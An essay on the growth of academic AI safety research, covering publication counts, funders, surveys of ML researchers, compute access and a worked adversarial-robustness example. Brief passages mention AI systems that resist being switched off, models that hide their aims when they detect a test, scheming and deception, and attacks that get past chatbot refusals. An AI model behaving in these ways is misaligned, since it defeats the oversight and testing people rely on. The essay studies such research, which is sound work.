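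The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. The researchers recommend reading their figures as a measure of how safety is entering mainstream AI research. They did not score papers on their relevance to extreme risks, because they found language models poor at judging this and thought that even people could disagree about it.

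### Subjects and funders

There were only 105 safety papers at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and adversarial robustness was the most common subject. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and has the most papers over the whole period, with 657. Alignment training follows with 457, then adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong) with 286.

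The researchers obtained the full text of about 2,300 of the papers and searched the first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They had a language model check each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of these. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund (a smaller funder connected to effective altruism) in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

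Open Philanthropy was therefore by far the most important philanthropic funder of this research, although it appears in the acknowledgments of only about 5% of the papers. The figure of 120 covers all eight years, so it includes work funded by grants made long after 2021. An acknowledgment also doesn't show that a paper depended on the money to exist.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. The 2019 share means little by itself, since one linked paper more or fewer would have changed it by about 11 percentage points. But the totals imply that roughly a third of all papers before 2026 had such a link, so the decline does not depend on those nine papers. The researchers estimated that they had missed about 10% of links, and adding these would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

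Meanwhile, the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The figures measure affiliation and funding better than influence, so the early funders may still have influenced some of these papers. For example, a former fellow who becomes a professor and pays students from a government grant would count as an outsider, as would a student who chose a topic after reading a problem list.

### A broader count

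The figure of 30,000 articles comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) reported that safety made up about 2% of all AI research from 2017 to 2022 and that yearly safety output grew by 315% over that time. Some prominent groups of articles dealt with data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data), fairness, gender bias, explainability and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

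ETO counts an article if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, this includes robustness, alignment and monitoring, but also unwanted bias, explainability, testing and user training. An article on gender bias in software that ranks job applicants would qualify, though it would probably fall under ethics and fairness in the conference count. ETO leaves out most work on privacy and general improvements in accuracy. It also normally leaves out research agendas, so most of the problem lists would not count as safety research.

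The definition is hard to apply consistently. According to the *Documentation* for ETO's database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, staff labelled 2,806 articles as safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. ETO then built a classifier to label the rest. In a test, the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that staff had labelled as safety, and 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety had that label from staff.

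If the classifier did equally well on the whole database, about 22,000 of the 30,000 articles it marked would be safety research, and it would have missed about 5,500 others, so the true total would be around 27,500. However, ETO drew some of the articles its staff labelled from conferences and workshops where safety research was likely to appear. Such research is much rarer in the database as a whole, so false positives are a bigger problem there. ETO's figures imply about 1.5 million AI articles in all. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant ones, a modest rate chosen for illustration, about 15,000 of the 30,000 would be mistakes.

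ETO's total is so much larger mainly because ETO searched journals, preprints and conferences of every kind instead of three selective conferences, and less because of its definition. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 16,042 papers, of which 114, or 0.7%, were about safety. ETO's pool was about 90 times as large, and safety was about three times as common in it. This comparison is rough because the periods and venues differ.

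The broad count also does not show the sharp rise in share. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was also growing quickly. The national figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply a total of about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) gives more than 130,000 articles on large language models for the same six years.

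Most of this broad literature seems to be academic. The ten companies with the most safety articles appear on fewer than 1,800 of the 56,000, although some articles do not list their authors' employers. Carnegie Mellon alone appears on 646 and Tsinghua University on 588. So academics were writing thousands of articles a year about how AI systems fail and how to make them more reliable, but very few of their conference papers dealt with the risks that had brought Open Philanthropy into the field.

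A third count helps a little in judging quality. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its maker, a former quantitative trader new to the field, started with about 350 known safety papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude pick out those clearly about safety. The maker thought that most papers in the database were not substantive and that their authors were mainly trying to build academic reputations. This is one newcomer's impression, and the database is weakest for 2020 and 2021, but a tenfold rise in papers need not mean ten times as much progress.

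### Help from people working on something else

A definition of safety research can also depend on the researcher's motive. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, compiled by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, includes only work that is motivated by the safety of transformative AI and substantively informs it. It would exclude a professor's work to make neural networks more reliable for use in hospitals, even if the results turned out to be useful for controlling a far more capable system.

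In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued that people who ignored academic work were underestimating the field. He was responding to claims from the effective altruism community that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Even if only a tiny part of their work was useful for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could add up to as much as the small dedicated field produced.

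He estimated the relevant share of academic AI research with a formula:

relevant share = C·CS·SL + S·SL

- **C** is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
- **S** is the share that aims to make existing systems safe, which Leech called short-term safety.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

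CS and SL are each a single quantity, not a product. CS is above zero because the two kinds of work overlap. If noise easily breaks a system, fixing that weakness makes the system both safer and more useful.

These values are illustrative and not Leech's own. Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, of whom 85% (76,500) work on capabilities and 2% (1,800) on short-term safety. If 5% of the capabilities work also helps with short-term safety, that adds the equivalent of 3,825 people, for a total of 5,625. If SL is 10%, the work of about 562 of them also helps with long-term safety.

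Leech then assumed that work which only happens to be relevant is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which reduces the 562 researchers to the equivalent of about 112. For comparison, he noted that a review of the dedicated field's output in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers. He also knew of 37 full-time researchers among the 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018.

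In this example, about two-thirds of the academic contribution comes from people who are trying to make AI more capable. The result also depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured:

| Assumptions | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers |
|---|---|
| SL 10%, discount 80% | 112 |
| SL 1%, discount 80% | 11 |
| SL 10%, discount 98% | 11 |
| SL 10%, discount 10% | 506 |

SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so cutting it from 10% to 1% cuts the result to a tenth. Leech acknowledged that SL would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems. One commenter on his post thought that not knowing about the larger risk might reduce the usefulness of someone's work by only 10%, but would not have been surprised by 98%. With everything else unchanged, those two reductions give results of 506 and 11.

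Leech was highly confident that academia made a notable contribution but had little confidence in his estimates of its size. He left out industry, other academic disciplines, and academia's advantages in training students and influencing policy. He also counted people at universities who worked directly on AGI safety as part of the dedicated field, to avoid counting them twice. He guessed that they did about a third of that field's work, so the total academic contribution would be larger than his formula suggests.

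### Whether unfocused work reaches the core problems

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that alignment probably needs "really focused attention". He expected people with other goals to contribute little to some of the core problems. He thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two contributions, but that it was more likely the discount should be much larger than 80%. He thought the dedicated field was doing something like 70% of the work, weighted by value.

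The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Shlegeris's estimate leaves the outsiders with 30% of the value. If 110 dedicated researchers produce the other 70%, the outsiders produce as much as 47 such researchers would, which corresponds to a discount of about 92% with the illustrative numbers above. He and Leech differed more over which problems the outsiders could solve, which a single total doesn't show. If safety needs solutions to several separate problems, a lot of work on robustness cannot make up for a lack of work on deception.

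Shlegeris also pointed to a tension in Leech's examples of useful academic ideas, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Shlegeris counted nine such ideas from two decades, yet Leech had said that two pieces of work from the dedicated field in 2019 alone seemed more significant than any of them. One of the two was about mesa-optimisers, trained models that pursue their own objectives, which may differ from the objective used in training.

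Leech answered that he had just come across the nine and that a proper search would find more. He had counted people because it was easy, but agreed that weighting by value would be better and asked whether anyone had reviewed contributions to alignment that way. He suggested that the real disagreement might be about how well general AI research skills carry over to alignment. He had assumed they carried over fairly well. After reading the replies, he concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

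Another commenter, who was helping hospitals to use AI in radiology, thought that more than 90% of explainability research did little to reveal how models actually work. In the commenter's view, most of it produced explanations after the fact to increase people's trust, often without testing whether that trust was justified. Leech said he tended to ignore such research. If the criticism is right, it also casts doubt on ETO's total, because explainability is one of the prominent subjects in it.

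Another commenter made a similar point about formal verification, one of the areas on the 2015 problem list. Better methods of proof can't show that a system "doesn't manipulate us" until someone can write a formal specification for that, and nobody yet can. The same commenter argued that most academic AI research was neutral or did more for capabilities than for safety, so its incidental benefits could come with harms that Leech's formula leaves out.

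The comparison itself also drew an objection, since almost every problem has a large academic field near it. One commenter said it would be odd to claim that animal welfare isn't neglected just because many academics study animals. Leech accepted that such indirect help might not change which causes deserve priority, but thought the absolute amount still mattered to anyone planning safety research, who would need to know whether thousands of capable people were about to join.

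He thought that if recent trends continued, ordinary academic incentives could produce more alignment work than the dedicated field. Safety had moved from the fringes of the internet into leading universities within ten years, and junior academics seemed to him much more willing to work on it than senior ones. One of the commenters who sided with Shlegeris about the past strongly agreed about the future, but thought that companies might do the work instead of universities.

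That prediction has held up well on the number of papers. By 2026, about five in six safety papers at the three conferences had no link to any organisation or funder on a list of safety groups that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The choice of subjects fits Shlegeris's argument better. Of the 2,328 papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, only 34 were mainly about scheming and deception, the danger behind two of the four failures in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Nine were about control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its operators. Researchers publish some work on these subjects outside the conferences, so the real totals are higher.

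## Why few academics took the problems up

In 2021, after five years of problem lists and grants, the three main ML conferences accepted only 31 safety papers by the strict count. Disbelief, career incentives, a lack of computing power and the funders' limits could each help explain this. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to see |
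|---|---|
| Academics did not believe the problems were real | Those who accept the arguments work on safety far more often than those who reject them |
| Safety research was bad for a career | Topics with datasets and clear scores attract people, and other topics do not, whatever people believe |
| Universities lacked computers and models | Cheap problems do well, while problems that need large models lag behind |
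| Funders had too few staff or gave too little | Good proposals go without money, and research grows when grants do |

### What researchers believed

The best early evidence is a survey from autumn 2019, which Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016 (49% according to the shorter version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022). This suggests that most ML researchers favoured more safety research two years before Open Philanthropy's call.

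But the survey defined safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who makes medical software more reliable could agree without having thought about an AI that resists being switched off. The 2016 survey had limited safety to research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave long-term existential risk as one example. The new wording may account for part of the increase.

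Respondents also rated their familiarity with safety research, and 15% chose the top of the scale, which the survey described as having worked on the topic. That year, only 0.3% of the papers at the main conferences were about safety by the strict count. The two figures needn't match, since respondents could have done the work in earlier years, but the gap suggests many of them had ordinary reliability in mind. They also rated value alignment significantly less important than the American public did, and failures of critical AI systems slightly more important.

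*Interviews* collects 97 conversations about the arguments themselves that Vael Gates held with researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six worked only in universities, and 38 of the 97 were PhD students, so the sample was close to the audience funders had been trying to reach.

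| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether people will ever build AGI | 75% said yes at some point in the interview |
| "Highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous" (paraphrased) | 55 of 97 accepted this at some point |
| "Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and this is dangerous" (paraphrased) | 55 of 97 accepted this at some point |
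| Whether they had heard of AI safety | 76% had |
| Whether they had heard of AI alignment | 41% had |
| Whether they would work on alignment | 13 of the 55 who discussed it were potentially interested |

The figures for the two arguments overstate agreement because they include people who accepted an argument at one moment and rejected it at another. Of the 95 people who answered on the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Those who rejected it often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too.

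Many also thought the danger was distant. Among those who expected AGI, 32% thought it would come within 50 years and 40% thought it would take 50 to 200. Nine months before ChatGPT came out, none of the dozen or so interviewees who worked on language clearly placed AGI within 50 years.

Interviewees who accepted the first argument were about as willing to work on alignment as those who rejected it, which suggests that disbelief was not the main obstacle. Among the fifty people who gave a view on both questions, about 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. This comparison is rough, because Gates tended not to ask frustrated or sceptical interviewees whether they would work on alignment, so the sceptics who answered were probably unusually receptive.

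Whether researchers expected AGI may matter more than the details of the arguments. Nobody who ruled it out was interested in alignment work, while 22% of those who expected it were interested or already working on it. But Gates asked only about five of the people who ruled it out whether they were interested.

### Agreeing without changing course

At the end of July 2022, Gates's team emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. The conversation had a lasting effect on the beliefs of 51% of them, but only 12 people (15%) had done anything new at work because of it. None of the 12 had expressed an interest in alignment during the interview. This could be chance, since only 11 of the people who had expressed interest answered the follow-up, but their interest was clearly a poor predictor of what they would do.

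Almost all of the interviewees who were interested said they needed to learn more first, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or felt too far from the forefront of research to be useful.

Researchers can want more safety research without doing any themselves. The question in the 2019 survey did not cover who should do the extra research or what they should give up for it. In a department of 100 where two people work on safety, all 100 could want that number to double, and 96 could still keep working on something else.

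People can also believe that AI poses catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of AI, about two-thirds of them academics. In the table of results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by less capable systems. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the sample included safety researchers from a fellowship programme, so concern in the wider field may have been lower.

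Field also found that 63% of the academics surveyed had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had included it among its five problems in 2016. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but it could equally be that people who dismiss a subject don't read about it.

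Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, talked about safety with between 100 and 200 other academics, most of them PhD students. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he wrote that most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. Professors and postdocs seemed quicker to dismiss it, though he had talked to only a handful. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did, and many preferred to relabel their existing topic. In a later review of the post, he guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions or began spreading the message. His guess is one advocate's impression, but it is not far from the 15% in Gates's follow-up.

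### How the case was put to them

Some academics may have rejected the way safety advocates presented the problem rather than the problem itself. Gates and Collin Burns, one of the 2021 Open Phil fellows, tested this in a small pilot. They asked 28 authors from the main ML conferences to read introductions to AI risk and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

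A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt did best, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by the New York University professor Samuel Bowman. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith did worst, although people in effective altruism liked them. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, which hoped to recruit researchers like those surveyed. The researchers wanted evidence and technical detail, and disliked philosophical arguments and anything that seemed speculative or dwelt on fears.

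It's less clear that better writing would have persuaded them. Readers of the pilot objected that Steinhardt wrote little about alignment in his posts, which might have won simply because he claimed less. Gates's talk is evidence against this, because it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and still did well. But the participants knew Gates was running the survey, and they may have trusted Steinhardt and Bowman because both were established in the field. A sample of 28 is too small to separate these effects.

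Hendrycks later explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did not fully discuss existential risk because much of its academic readership would not have been receptive. This probably made the paper easier to accept, but it also gave readers less reason to choose the problems that mattered most for advanced AI over those closest to their existing work.

### What a student needs to publish

The academics Hobbhahn met knew they could lose publications and their colleagues' respect by moving into safety. Until quite recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe", according to David Krueger in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A PhD student had to worry about what an adviser, conference reviewers and future hiring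 committees would think.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student has four years to produce papers. In a familiar area, with public datasets and code to start from, each paper takes eight months and has a 50% chance of acceptance. In a new area, the student must first build the test, so each paper takes a year, and reviewers who don't know the subject accept only 30%. On average, the student would have three papers accepted in the familiar area and about one in the new area.

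| | Familiar area | New area |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written in four years | 6 | 4 |
| Expected number accepted | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance that none is accepted | About 2% | 24% |

A grant pays the student's stipend without changing any of these numbers, but a good dataset could improve all of them by saving the student time and giving reviewers a result they know how to judge.

Conference reviewing is partly random, which adds to the risk. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had two separate committees review the same 10% of submissions. Each committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other had accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if both had chosen at random. A student who has spent a year on one unfamiliar problem is less able to absorb an unlucky rejection than an author with many papers under review.

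The system also favours some safety problems over others. A student studying robustness can have a computer score a model's performance on altered photographs in minutes, at almost no cost. A student studying scalable oversight may have to recruit and pay people to judge a model's answers, and many universities require an ethics board to approve this first. The results arrive slowly and vary from person to person. If careers were the main obstacle, academics would probably take up robustness much sooner than oversight, even if they thought oversight more important. This fits the conference papers from 2020 to 2022, in which adversarial robustness was the most common safety subject.

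### Whether academic standards help

Some safety advocates saw the pressure to publish as a strength. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay by a member of the effective altruism community, argues that having to publish makes researchers solve concrete problems and gives them regular feedback. In this view, vague problems kept excellent researchers away, and safety advocates could attract them by defining smaller ones.

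One commenter proposed that safety specialists create an equivalent of the ImageNet challenge, a contest to recognise the objects in a large public collection of photographs. Academics would then solve it, as a University of Toronto group had done with ImageNet in 2012 using a neural network called AlexNet. This would draw on a strength of the ML field, where researchers who have never met can work on the same test, see at once whether a method is better, and build on each other's small improvements.

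Other commenters thought this would reward the wrong work. A student who needs a paper soon will choose work that can be finished quickly with current models. The central problems of alignment may take longer and have no agreed definition. If someone simplifies one enough to fit into a paper, researchers may improve their scores on the simplified version without making progress on the original problem, as can happen with anomaly detection. One commenter suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AGI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing.

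They also disagreed about what academics had contributed. One commenter said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, had been well defined for at least two years, but that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The essay's author replied that two of the most widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions, LIME and SHAP, had come from universities. Both points can be true, because LIME and SHAP estimate which parts of an input affected the prediction and don't trace the computation inside the network.

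The argument depends on whether a problem can be made small enough for a paper and still resemble the original, which probably varies by problem. Researchers can test whether a monitor detects a backdoor planted in a model. It is much harder to design a fair test for a model that hides its aims whenever it detects signs of a test. Academic methods are better suited to the first problem, so more academics working in the usual way would have advanced backdoor detection more than the second problem.

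The safety community also made it harder for academics to take up the problems by publishing much of its work outside academic channels. Hobbhahn found that academics often ignored blog posts but took papers seriously, even before peer review. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at ML conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write ML papers, or were too busy. According to Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, skipping academic publication let these researchers work faster but with less outside scrutiny. It also left newcomers with few papers to cite and few reviewers who knew the subject.

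### Computing power and access to models

Companies moved far ahead of universities in this period. The computing power used in the largest AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for computing power for their time, the share produced by academic groups fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers were producing about 81% of these models.

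The gap was widest for large models trained on unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies produced 16 on their own and universities produced one on their own. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) counted 25 state-of-the-art language and vision models from industry teams that year and two from academic teams. The ten largest models of 2023 all came from companies, according to a study cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025).

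Universities still had far more researchers than companies. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech cited an estimate that companies published about a tenth as many AI papers as academics. So most researchers who might have studied large language models worked at universities that could not build one.

The difference was smaller in ordinary projects but still large. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that groups with company researchers used machines about five times as powerful as those of other groups. Most of this hardware consists of GPUs, the chips researchers use to train neural networks. Among the natural language processing researchers surveyed for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, 6.6% of those who answered,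 had about 86% of all the GPUs reported. According to the survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a typical academic in April 2024 could use four GPUs for days at a time.

Academics did not have to train a large model themselves if someone else released one:

| Model | When outsiders could use it | Parameters | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | Autumn 2018 | Up to 340 million | Free download |
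| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 for a small version, November 2019 for the full model | 1.5 billion | Free download |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 by invitation, November 2021 without a waiting list | 175 billion | Paid online interface |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI, a volunteer research group) | June 2021 | 6 billion | Free download |

Memory limited what a university group could do with these models. A model usually takes about two bytes of memory per parameter to run. Training it further by the standard method takes about 16, because the computer also has to store information about how it is changing each parameter. GPT-J therefore needed about 12 gigabytes to run and 96 to train further. Four GPUs with 40 gigabytes each, a common size for the best chips at the time, were just about enough for both. A model the size of GPT-3 needed 350 gigabytes to run and 2,800 to train further, which would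 have taken about 70 of the same GPUs.

More GPUs would not have helped with GPT-3, because OpenAI did not release its parameters. Researchers could send it text through the interface and read its replies, which let them look for false statements or harmful answers, but not examine the network's internals or try a new training method on it. GPT-J allowed both, but it was much smaller and less capable, and it came out only four months before Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

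Academics could move quickly once they had a model. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. That was more than twice the number of safety papers at all three conferences in 2021. No funder had to persuade academics to switch to BERT, because it improved results on tasks they already worked on and came with established tests.

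A lack of computing power cannot explain why so little safety research was done on other topics. Most of the experiments proposed in 2016 needed only a small simulated world or an ordinary image or speech model. A student with one GPU could have measured side effects or reward hacking, but the main conferences accepted only nine safety papers in 2019. Even much later, many academic projects needed just four to eight GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

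Access to models probably mattered more for academics' beliefs and careers. Gates's interviewees wanted examples of the problem in current systems, and the clearest would come from the most capable models, which were the hardest for academics to study. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers thought they had to join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees had little more access than academics. Pay was another reason to leave academia, since the average computer science PhD stipend was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

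### Few grantmakers and few ready projects

Open Philanthropy's technical safety team was very small for a team trying to change an academic field. Daniel Dewey led the programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was managing them both, and Asya Bergal was giving the team half her time. All three full-time members left for other jobs in 2021, the year of the call for proposals. Bergal took over the call and the PhD fellowship, and Karnofsky handled some of the larger grants, but for a time nobody was in overall charge.

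Ajeya Cotra began making grants in autumn 2022 and was soon dealing full-time with people, most of them professors, who had lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. For most of 2023 she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She put off new open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications.

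Some professors must have missed out on a grant or a useful conversation because of the staff shortage, but it did not strictly limit spending. Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical safety in 2022, considerably more than in any of the previous several years, with fewer staff. A large grant can take little more staff time than a small one. A shortage is most likely to reduce small grants to professors new to the subject, because somebody has to find the professors, discuss their ideas and judge whether they are relabelling existing work.

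Peter Favaloro, who joined Cotra in this work, also thought a lack of technical grantmakers had held the programme back. But when the staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint in 2016.

The shortage of ready projects may have been partly a result of the shortage of staff. A professor who has never worked on safety is unlikely to have a good proposal waiting. Liang received a planning grant and held detailed discussions with Open Philanthropy before his main award, and a team of one to three people could not have done this with hundreds of professors. The shortage of projects may also reflect a high standard or a real lack of good ideas, but Open Philanthropy has not published enough about rejected proposals for outsiders to tell.

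The 2015 call and the fellowships drew plenty of applicants. Most of the lower-ranked projects Open Philanthropy looked at from that call went fairly well, so some good work probably went unfunded. But many of the applicants would have continued with similar research anyway, and the number of applications doesn't measure how many were ready to change subject.

The grants were also small compared with the field. The two Future of Life Institute rounds, the faculty grants, the fellowships and the 2021 call came to about $67 million. At $110,000 per student per year, that would have paid for about 600 student-years, or 60 students at a time over ten years. Leech's lower estimate is that 84,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so 60 students would have been fewer than one in a thousand. The money could change the field only if many others followed the people it funded.

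NSF and similar government grants tend to be restricted to funding students, which makes it hard for professors to pay for computing, engineers or data labelling. Philanthropic money could cover these costs, and a funder that wanted academics to study large models could have made them a larger part of its grants. Open Philanthropy did some of this when it offered to pay for model access in the 2021 call.

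### What changed after ChatGPT

The number of safety papers at the main conferences roughly doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. The timing is consistent with a response to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. Submissions for ICLR 2023 closed before its release, and those for ICML 2023 closed only two months after it. The deadlines for the 2024 conferences ran from September 2023 to May 2024, which gave researchers 10 to 18 months to start and finish a project.

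This rise counts against the explanation that funders' limits kept academics out of safety. Open Philanthropy's technical safety programme had barely any staff in 2023, when researchers were doing much of the work for the 2024 papers. A growing share of papers also had no link to a known safety organisation or funder. Academics evidently did not need a specialist funder to take up safety once they had other reasons to, although earlier grants had paid to train some of the people they learned from.

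Universities did not catch up in computing power either. By 2025 the most advanced models needed more than 100,000 GPUs to train, according to Transformer. But access to models improved when Meta released Llama to researchers in February 2023 and the more openly licensed Llama 2 that July. The smallest versions had seven billion parameters and needed about 14 gigabytes of memory, so they could run on a single good GPU. Students could now look inside fairly capable chatbots, retrain them and try to break their safeguards.

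Belief changed too, and Bengio was the best-known example. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Still, many academics remained sceptical. On average, those in Field's survey slightly agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about (3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5). Changing beliefs could still have been a cause of the rise, because safety papers were only 4% of the total in 2024, so it would have been enough for a few researchers in every hundred to change their minds.

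Career incentives best explain which subjects grew. After ChatGPT, a student could type a harmful request, see whether the model refused, and measure how often a new attack got past the refusal. Reviewers had used chatbots and didn't need a long argument about future machines to see why the work mattered. Alignment training and red-teaming, which produce results of this kind, became two of the largest subjects in the conference count. Scheming and deception remained rare subjects, though some of the safety researchers who first tried to interest academics considered them among the greatest dangers.

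## Adversarial robustness, the problem academics took up most

Academics took up one of the listed problems, adversarial robustness, in large numbers. By September 2025, they and researchers at companies had written more than 13,000 papers about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. Their work gives some idea of what to expect when a safety problem attracts many academics.

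### The attacker's rules

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed alignment researchers a photograph that a leading model labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers had discovered this weakness about ten years earlier.

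To compare defences, researchers needed rules for what an attacker may do. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. In the standard setting, the attacker knows everything about the model and may raise or lower each number by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon), often 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The attack succeeds if the model then gives the wrong label.

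Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defender's task in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- **θ** is the list of the model's parameters.
- **x** is a picture and **y** is its correct label.
- **E** is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data.
- **δ** is the change the attacker makes to the picture.
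- **S** is the set of allowed changes, here all those that move no pixel by more than ε.
- **L** is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a picture.

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which finds parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. Ordinary training leaves out δ and minimises the loss on unaltered pictures.

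### An example with four pixels

Suppose a picture of a cat has four pixels, with brightness values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. Its output is "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. In this example, ε is 0.1.

Model A has the weights 2, −4, 1 and −1. Its score is 1.6 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it correctly classifies the image as "cat". The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. The pixels become 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the score falls to 1.4 − 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3. Model A now classifies the image as "dog". No allowed change could lower the score further, because the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the weights without their signs, or 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

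Model B has the weights 1, 0, 0 and −1 and gives the original picture a score of 0.4. The attacker can lower this by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so model B still answers "cat". With a standard loss for this kind of classifier, ln(1 + e^(−score)) for a cat, the two models compare as follows:

| | Score, original picture | Loss | Score, worst change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
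| Model B | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

On this picture, ordinary training would select model A and the min-max formula would select model B. Model B's score on the unaltered picture is slightly lower because it gives the first pixel half as much weight, but its smaller weights mean that an attacker's changes lower the score less.

Real pictures have many more pixels, so tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in the score. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight were 1 or −1, an attacker who could change each number by at most 8/255 could move the score by about 96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 2. This is one reason a model can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker.

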